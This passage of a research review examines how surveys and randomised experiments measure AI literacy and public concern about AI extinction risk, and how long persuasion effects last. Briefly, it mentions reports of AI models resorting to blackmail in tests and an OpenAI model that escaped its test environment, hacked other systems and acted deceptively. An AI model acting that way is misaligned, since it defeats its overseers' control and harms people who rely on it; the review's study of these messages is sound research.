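People can overrate or underrate their own AI literacy. Zhang and colleagues identified 43 teachers with high self-ratings and lower test scores, and 59 with low self-ratings and near-average scores. Of the 186 teachers who had learned about AI literacy before, 75 were in a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. A course that gave people confidence but taught them nothing would look successful on a self-rating scale. A review completed in mid-2024, which Verí takes as a starting point, found 13 self-rating scales and only three tests.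 Researchers have since added several tests.

Self-ratings can also miss improvement. The workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) improved how pupils managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, but barely changed how they rated themselves, and those ratings did not predict their performance. Even a test can miss what people have learned if it does not match the course. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees who did better on a general AI literacy test also did better on the final course quizzes, but the general test did not appear to detect what the course had taught them.

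### How wording changes the answer

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Pollsters soon began measuring public concern by asking whether people agreed with it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, asked American adults about it within days, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two later surveys that used the same wording. The table compares their results with answers to other questions about AI risk.

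| Question | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the CAIS statement? | 2,407 American adults, June 2023 | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed | Rethink Priorities |
| Agree with the CAIS statement? | 1,001 American voters, July 2023 | 70% agreed | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Agree with the CAIS statement? | 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% agreed | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
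| How much do you worry about AI in daily life? | American adults, June 2023 | 68% "only a little bit" or not at all | Rethink Priorities |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction by 2100? | American adults, June 2023 | Mean 26%, median 15%, most common answer about 1% | Rethink Priorities |
| Which causes of extinction on this list are most likely? | British adults, 2023 (YouGov) | 17% chose AI | Rethink Priorities |
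| Name three likely causes of extinction | 1,452 British adults, 2024 | 9% named AI | Rethink Priorities |

Therefore, 59% could agree with the statement even if the public seldom thinks about the subject. As Rethink Priorities warn, this result does not show that most Americans want a particular law. The 26% who disagreed do not all think AI is safe. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. Many objected to comparing AI with dangers such as nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad"). People who reject the statement for that reason could still support action to make AI safer.

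A different problem with the probability question is that the result depends on how the answers are summarised and what format they take. From the same data, a campaign group could report that Americans put the chance of extinction at 26%, and a sceptic could report that the most common answer is 1%. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked about extinction using a scale in words instead of percentages, and about two-thirds said it was "not at all likely". Experiments with AI researchers have also found that the answer format changes the estimates.

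Listing AI as an option makes people more likely to choose it, probably by more than the drop from 17% to 9% suggests. YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the later survey named three. The extra answers should have raised the figure for every cause. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%, but AI fell. Rethink Priorities suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may fear that naming it would look silly. Open questions also have a weakness, because somebody has to interpret the answers. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey of 300 Americans. Its organiser calls the method rough because some participants gave careless or contradictory replies.

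Small changes to a statement can also affect how much people agree with it. Rethink Priorities (2025) showed some American adults a statement that the ethical problems of AI, such as bias, deserve more attention than speculative dangers. Others saw a version without the comparison and agreed with it more. People who agreed with the first version also tended to agree that AI poses severe dangers, although specialists often treat the two views as rivals. They were probably expressing a general unease about AI, and an evaluator who saw only one of the answers could easily mistake it for a considered position.

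### Do some surveys assume the risk they measure?

The most quoted survey of AI researchers has drawn a related objection. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2,778 who took part. Half put the probability at 5% or more.

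Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders who campaign on existential risk.

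Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it matters whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. On bias, she pointed to her own writing on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the group hid the topic in its invitations, paid participants, and had test respondents think aloud while answering to find confusing questions.

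Hiding the topic and paying respondents are good ways to address the suspicion that mainly worried researchers replied, but they do not address Dietterich's objection to the assumptions built into the questions. A better check is to ask a different kind of question, as O'Donovan and colleagues did with their open question. That question is also biased, because it allows only one main worry and so favours everyday harms over an unlikely catastrophe. An evaluator who wants to know what people think about existential risk should ask both kinds of question and publish the exact wording.

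### Education or propaganda?

Some critics would call all of these programmes propaganda. In their view, a sponsor decides what the public should believe, pays for a film or lesson that presents the supporting facts, and measures success by how many people come to agree. The audience may not know who paid, and pupils in a school cannot leave. Where experts disagree, the sponsor has chosen a side for the audience.

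There is evidence for this worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is openly about how to mobilise the public on AI risk, and it argues against talking directly about extinction because this will not build the intended movement. That judgement about what works would hold whether or not extinction were likely. Rethink Priorities similarly suggests that public support for AI safety might increase if more people heard the replies to common objections. The same criticism applies to programmes that companies or governments fund to make people optimistic about AI.

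A programme's content alone is often not enough to tell whether it is education or campaigning. Several people who rejected the CAIS statement said that AI can only do what humans program it to do. Correcting that mistake is ordinary teaching, but it may also win support for regulation, and a teacher and a campaigner might correct it in the same words. The proposed criteria are therefore based on how a programme treats its audience.

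One test of a lesson on AI is whether it shows both sides. Since the Beutelsbach consensus of 1976, teachers of civic education in Germany must present as controversial whatever scholars and politicians dispute, and must not overwhelm pupils with their own opinion. Under such a rule, a lesson on existential risk would give the arguments for the "tool" view as well as the "agent" view that Field describes. It need not give every claim equal time, and two sides may be too few, since many researchers think that misuse or misinformation deserves the attention instead.

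Another criterion is whether the programme names its sponsor and states the sponsor's aims. Disclosure lets people allow for the sponsor's interests, though it does not make the content balanced. A campaign group that argues openly for a treaty is doing nothing improper, even if it leaves out its opponents' case. The propaganda objection is much stronger against a campaign presented as a neutral lesson, particularly in schools.

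The most useful criterion for an evaluator is whether the programme tests understanding rather than agreement. "Should governments pause the development of advanced AI?" tests whether people agree with a policy. A better test of understanding is "Explain why some researchers expect an advanced AI to resist being switched off, and give one reason why others doubt it", because a well-informed sceptic and a well-informed campaigner could both get full marks.

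## Randomised experiments with messages about AI risk

The simplest experiments on this subject test the effect of a single sentence. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, researchers told some participants in a national American survey that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. They told others that it brings many dangers and could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither sentence. Adding pictures of real or fictional machines made no difference.

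Later researchers used headlines, articles and packets of several pages. Because they assigned the texts to readers at random, they can show that a text changed people's answers, which an opinion poll cannot do.

These experiments are a poor guide, however, to what a programme achieves over years. Participants read what researchers give them and rarely hear from anyone who disagrees with it. Outside the experiment, people choose their own films and news, and many who dislike a message never see it. An experiment can therefore overstate a text's effect in ordinary life. It can also understate the effect of a long campaign, because hundreds of encounters with a message may have a much larger effect than one reading. Most researchers also ask their questions within minutes, so they cannot tell whether a change lasts.

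### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics of existential-risk campaigns say talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

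Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, which were all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants in all groups then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened (impact).

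Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone, so they adjusted their P values. (A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.) The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P value |
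|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
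| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 points on the five-point scale would be an effect size of about 0.23 if answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, a typical value. The loosely worded question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi concede that people may have confused likelihood with impact when answering.

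Only one result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had seen the existential-risk headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points. This difference narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold after adjustment, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published P value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a large distraction effect on this question but not a slight one.

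Participants also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that public debate should take both kinds of risk seriously at the same time.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms. But the critics also worry that the two kinds of risk compete for limited attention, such as space on a newspaper's front page or time for debate in parliament. Ratings cannot measure that competition, because a participant can give both kinds of risk a high score.

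### A packet of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Critics say that verbs like "think" and "understand" lead readers to overestimate the technology. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave packets of articles to Americans with no background in computer science, and analysed 815 responses. Four of the packets were neutral in tone and seven or eight pages long. Two described the language models behind chatbots, and two described recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each subject, one packet used human terms and the other used plain language. For example, one packet said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind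 them".

The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The data on whether AI is good for society were about eight times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had one.

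To check that a single session could change anyone's views, they gave another group a packet of warnings. It contained excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The table shows how the 97 people in this group changed their answers.

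| Outcome | Change | P value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive (five-point scale) | −0.40, from 2.25 to 1.85 | Below 0.001 |
| Safety testing of AI is effective (five-point scale) | −0.32, from 2.17 to 1.85 | 0.001 |
| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14, from 3.21 to 3.07 | 0.092 |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 percentage points | 0.032 |
| AI will be at least as good as human doctors | −4 percentage points | 0.320 |
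| Would prefer AI to a human doctor | −6 percentage points | 0.103 |
| AI will be at least as good as human teachers | +4 percentage points | 0.208 |
| Would prefer AI to human teachers | −4 percentage points | 0.083 |
| AI can substitute for human interaction | −3 percentage points | 0.287 |
| Average of the six questions on replacing people | No change | 0.893 |
| User's responsibility for harm (average rank, 1 to 3) | +0.02 | 0.731 |
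| Developer's responsibility for harm (average rank, 1 to 3) | +0.05 | 0.325 |
| AI system's responsibility for harm (average rank, 1 to 3) | −0.07 | 0.186 |

Only the first two changes remain significant after a correction for testing 13 outcomes. They amount to 10% and 8% of the scale's full range.

Hou and colleagues compared the warning group only with its own earlier answers, so this part of their study amounts to a before-and-after survey. But the readers of the neutral packets were also chosen at random, so they can serve as a control group. Their answers became slightly more favourable, by an average of 0.19 points on safety testing and 0.10 on AI's effect on society. Subtracting those increases from the warning group's changes suggests that the warnings lowered both answers by about half a point.

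The same comparison reverses the result on loss of control. Hou and colleagues asked participants about milder statements before the reading (such as that people may rely too much on AI) than after it (such as that humans may be unable to turn an advanced AI off), so the small drop in agreement in the warning group doesn't show that it became less worried. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell less among readers of the warnings (by 0.14 points) than among readers of the neutral packets (by 0.29 to 0.75). The warnings therefore probably did increase fear of losing control, but the estimated size of the increase depends heavily on which neutral packet is used for comparison.

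This comparison is also flawed, because Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored too low on a comprehension test. That removed 19% of one neutral group but only 3% of the warning group, so the remaining groups may differ in more than what they read. Some of the change may also come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants were paid $16.50 for taking part, whereas a campaign's audience is unpaid.

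### When people hear the other side

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the chance again.

In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it the same. The real arguments for AI risk raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, a small change given that the mean estimate was 24% and the median 11%. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the percentages imply that about 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% or 7% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

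The main poll gave no counterarguments. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had said they found the argument fairly compelling.

If this reversal held up, it would matter a great deal to sponsors, because a programme could raise concern in a one-sided test and lower it in practice. A lesson that presents both sides, as German civic education requires, will include the counterarguments, and a campaign's opponents will supply them if the campaign does not. But the evidence is thin. The polls with and without counterarguments ran separately, so people were not randomly assigned to one or the other, and the reversal is based on 40 people. AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy", and there seems to be no published replication.

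The order of the material may also explain some of the reversal, because the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them. One reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a reply to see whether the effect disappears. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports higher estimates after a Harvard event that included a two-sided conversation, so hearing both sides does not always lower concern.

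AI Impacts told some participants that they were about to read an argument that AI might threaten humanity, then showed them a text about AI helping to produce music. Participants rated this dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. People's opinion of an argument is evidently a weak guide to whether it will change their beliefs.

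Asking people directly whether they have changed their minds is no more reliable. In an informal pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of respondents said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk had made them more concerned, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Such questions encourage people to report a change. AI Impacts instead asked people for a number twice, and about two-thirds gave the same number both times. The two studies used different materials, but the gap between their results is wide enough to make self-reported change look unreliable.

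### An experiment with AI experts

Members of the public may be easy to influence because they have not thought much about AI risk. Experts should be harder to move, and Field included a small experiment in the survey of 111 AI experts to find out. The survey software assigned each of them one of four readings at random:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, summarising the fear that advanced AI will not share human goals
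- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which concentrates on dangers from other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a dramatic account of the near future
- an article from the magazine WIRED about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the dramatic account produced much the same response as the magazine article. Some experts disagreed with what they had read, including one who objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph.

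Field may be right that experts' worldviews are difficult to shift, but this experiment is too small to establish it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment would probably have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found among the public, which was perhaps 0.2 standard deviations. The people who dropped out may also have reacted differently from those who stayed.

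### Which messages people prefer

Campaigners often ask which message is strongest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. It is the work of people from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, who want to mobilise the public to demand regulation.

One experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

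The test randomised which messages appeared together, but everyone did the same task, there was no control group, and nobody's opinion of AI was measured before and after. It can therefore rank the messages, but it is not a randomised experiment on whether they change people's minds. One theme would have finished last whether all 18 messages made people more concerned or none did.

A theme's rank also depends on how well the team wrote its three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A popular theme also may not lead to action. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

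The team offers three reasons why extinction did so badly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they have not experienced. The team did not test these reasons, but the results fit the third better than the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they scored higher. In the focus groups, concern about children centred on teenagers who had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, and these stories also involve death but describe something any parent can imagine.

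### Do extinction messages work?

The campaigners' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public is compatible with the experiments in which warnings of catastrophe changed people's answers. An extinction message may change what someone believes about AI and still be less likely than a message about jobs to make that person sign a petition. A low rank also does not mean that the message drives people away. To find out how each message affects what people do, researchers would have to randomly assign them to a message about jobs, a message about extinction or neither, and then count how many act. Hoes and Gilardi offered some participants a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

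Which message works best also depends on what the sponsor wants. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger gave 1,200 Americans articles on existential risk that appealed to fear, hope or both, and compared them with a control group. Fear raised people's sense of risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful article increased support for regulation the most, apparently because it made people more confident that regulation would work. Roniger wrote the articles and accepts that they differed in more than emotion, so the comparison between fear and hope is less certain than the finding that such articles can raise concern.

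Advice to avoid frightening people sometimes comes from organisations whose goal is not to warn about losing control of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm. The research behind it involved 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024, but that total includes interviews and group discussions as well as survey experiments. FrameWorks Institute wanted people to understand how better design can reduce bias and help marginalised communities. A message could achieve that without making people more worried about losing control of AI.

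*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it more than stories about large numbers of people. Campaigners cannot easily tell such stories about extinction because it has no individual victims yet. This may be part of the difficulty in raising concern about extinction.

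A real incident may be the nearest substitute. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with American conservatives and liberals, who used dials to register their reactions to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer saw catastrophic risk as far-fetched. Engagious also made other changes to the script between rounds and did not assign people to the rounds at random, so the incident may not explain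 all of the difference.

The AI Impacts polls also give reason to doubt appeals to authority, because the argument that experts are worried was the least effective of the eleven at raising people's estimates. One reader of the post suggested that this was because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, and many participants had started with a higher figure. The argument may therefore have reassured them. Campaigners who quote experts' estimates should find out what their audience already believes. If the second Engagious script does as well in a randomised experiment, they may also do better to explain what an AI system has actually done than to list famous people who fear it.

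## Experiments that check whether changed opinions last

Very few experiments on attitudes to AI have followed up with their participants later. No published experiment seems to have tested a warning about extinction and questioned the same people again after several months.

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv came closest, in an experiment with about 1,500 American online workers in early 2023. They paid the workers to judge the tone of eight expert comments, randomly assigning each worker a set that was mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it or about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers answered a survey that appeared to come from a different employer and asked whether algorithms should replace officials in various decisions. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* incorrectly describes this gap as "weeks". Compared with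 workers who had read about fashion, those who had read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

Disguising the survey made it harder for the workers to guess what the researchers hoped to find. But the experiment was about algorithms in government offices, and it shows only that an effect can last for a week. An experiment with a robot film followed up after two weeks. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise that raised people's self-reported AI literacy and made them harder for an AI system to persuade, but it leaves the question of whether these effects last to future research.

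Studies of political persuasion offer better evidence, but their participants discussed British government policy, basic income or social media rather than the dangers of advanced AI. Opinions on those dangers are probably less settled, which could make them easier to change and to change back.

### Months after a persuasive conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had AI systems try to persuade British adults on political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. A month later, they surveyed people who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o again. The first conversation retained 36% of its immediate effect and the second retained 42%. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that newspaper opinion pieces also still affected readers' policy views after a month.

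Much less of the change in opinion remained after a longer delay. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, after a delay of five to ten months (median ten), they questioned 2,782 people, about 69% of the original sample, again about the British policies participants had discussed.

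| Persuader | Immediate effect (points out of 100) | Effect at follow-up | 95% confidence interval | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour in a separate experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect. They had registered their plans for the main experiments in advance, but not their plans for these follow-ups.

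If messages about AI risk fade as much, their lasting effects will be very hard to detect. The headlines about existential risk that Hoes and Gilardi tested had an immediate effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, so if 14% remained, the lasting effect would be about 0.03. An experiment would need roughly 15,000 people in each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting that, or fewer if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers.

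Both of these studies paid people to hold a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used, and randomly divided these users into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations.

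Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the effect of the eight weeks was so small. The study therefore cannot show how long that effect or the effect of 0.36 lasted.

### Does the fading stop?

Suppose a film raises agreement with a treaty on AI by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a month later the gap between viewers and the control group is 4 points. What happens next depends on whether any of the change is permanent. A simple formula covers the possibilities:

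effect after t months = c + (10 − c) × sᵗ

Here c is the part of the effect that never fades, and s is the share of the rest that survives each month. The table shows three combinations of c and s that all give 4 points after one month.

| Months after the film | Same share lost every month (c = 0, s = 0.4) | Two points are permanent (c = 2, s = 0.25) | Loss stops after a month (c = 4, s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
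| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 4 |

An evaluator who measures the effect only immediately and after one month cannot tell these cases apart. The formula has three unknowns (the starting effect, c and s), so estimating them takes at least three surveys after the film, and a fourth is needed to check whether the formula fits the fading. A sensible schedule would be immediately after the film, then at one month, three months, and six months or later.

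The later surveys also need enough people. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 870 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a remaining change of 0.6 points from one of 4 points at three months. Distinguishing a change of 2 points from almost none at six months takes about 2,550 in each group. Waiting a full year would hardly widen that gap, and more participants would have dropped out by then.

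Together, the two British studies suggest that effects fade more slowly over time. If 42% of an effect survived each month, 1.3% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten, but Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found 14%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different AI models and participants.

Velez and colleagues recorded fading in more detail in a test they ran before their main experiment. For nine days, whenever social media came up, their chatbot argued to one group that it benefits mental health and gave the other group a balanced account. They then compared the two groups' opinions in seven surveys.

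| Weeks after the first survey | Effect (standard deviations) | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.060 | 35% |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 16% |

Each effect has a margin of error of about ±0.08. The figures therefore fit both a steady loss of about 16% a week, which would leave 0.03 after nine weeks, and a fall that levels off at about 0.06. Seven surveys are not enough to tell whether an effect this small will disappear.

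The gap between viewers and the control group can shrink even if viewers keep their new opinions, because the control group may catch up by seeing the film later or meeting the same warnings in the news. This is quite likely for a subject as prominent as AI. Researchers can check by looking at each group's average separately. If the viewers' average has held steady and the control group's has moved towards it, the film changed minds earlier than events would have done, which may still be useful to a sponsor who wants opinions to change quickly.

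### What might make a change last

Opinions that people form through careful thought tend to last longer than those they form with little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) therefore had reason to expect the AI's effects to fade faster than the humans'. The AI's replies averaged almost 300 words and arrived in under a second, which may have left people little chance to think of objections. Its effects did not fade faster, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a difference in either direction in the share of the effect that remained.

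*Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, also looked at chatbot conversations about legal markets in kidneys and free trade. Some overall change in attitudes remained after 18 weeks. In a second study, people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed more, but how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to how much they changed. The link with vivid memory is only a correlation, and a conversation may be more memorable because it changed someone's mind.

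To isolate the effect of effort, researchers would have to present arguments to some people in conversation, give others the same arguments to read, and question both groups months later. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversations were initially 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but a larger initial effect can fade just as fast as a smaller one.

Discussion has produced a longer-lasting result. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues describe an event where more than 500 randomly selected American voters spent a weekend deliberating on five major issues. About a year later, their voting intentions differed significantly from those of a control group. This is encouraging for programmes built around meetings, such as the library discussions that Humanity AI funds. However, a weekend takes far more time and attention than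 a film, so discussion alone may not explain the result. People who accept such an invitation may also be unusually open to changing their minds. And voting intentions can shift because people have become more engaged in politics, even if their views on the issues haven't changed lastingly.

Most long campaigns rely on repetition, but the evidence for it is disappointing. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks. People whose earlier conversations had offered the chatbot more openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The effect was about three times the average among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, but less than twice the average when the researchers extended the period to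 a week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of each mention wore off quickly.

But these doses were very weak. The chatbot never raised basic income with 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, and when it did raise the subject, it typically spent about 54 words on it. The experiment is better evidence about scattered reminders than about a series of films or lessons. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list the effect of repeated full conversations as a question for future research.

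Even if repetition works, it may sustain an effect only while it continues. Suppose a monthly video adds 10 points every time and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The effect then settles at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each video and falls to about 7 just before the next. Once the videos stop, the effect fades at the same rate as it would after a single video. This example also assumes that the twelfth video works as well as the first, which is optimistic.

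New information might outlast a new framing, because someone can remember a fact after the mood of a message has worn off. The social media test gives this some support. After eight weeks, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower, which was 56% of the original effect. For all the questions together, 35% remained, but the difference could easily be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that prompting AI to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, but they measured this immediately after the conversation. The 2026 study used the same approach for its policy conversations, and most of the effect still disappeared. In the Waterloo thesis, stories were the only type of argument that still had an effect after seven weeks. Sponsors therefore have no good evidence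 yet that facts about AI will stay with an audience longer than a well-told story.

### When people do not come back

Some participants miss the later surveys, which can make an effect seem to last when it hasn't. Suppose 1,000 people see a film about AI risk and 1,000 see one about gardening. A month later, 40% of each group support a treaty, so the AI film has had no lasting effect. In the gardening group, 800 people answer the follow-up survey, and 40% of them support the treaty. In the AI group, all 400 supporters answer, but only 400 of the 600 opponents do, because the film annoyed the rest. Support among those who answered in the AI group is therefore 50%, and the researchers report a lasting effect of 10 percentage points. Both groups had a response rate of 80%, so comparing the rates would not have revealed the problem.

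Researchers therefore also check who left. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), some people talked with an AI about their misconceptions, others had a neutral conversation with an AI, and the rest read a textbook. After two months the groups had lost 11%, 20% and 8% of their members respectively. Those who left had held their misconceptions about as strongly at the start as those who stayed. That is reassuring, but the comparison combined all the groups, and people with the same starting beliefs may have reacted differently to the lesson. Velez and colleagues made a stricter check. About 81% of each group answered their final survey, and they found no sign that the people who answered differed between groups on 20 characteristics measured beforehand.

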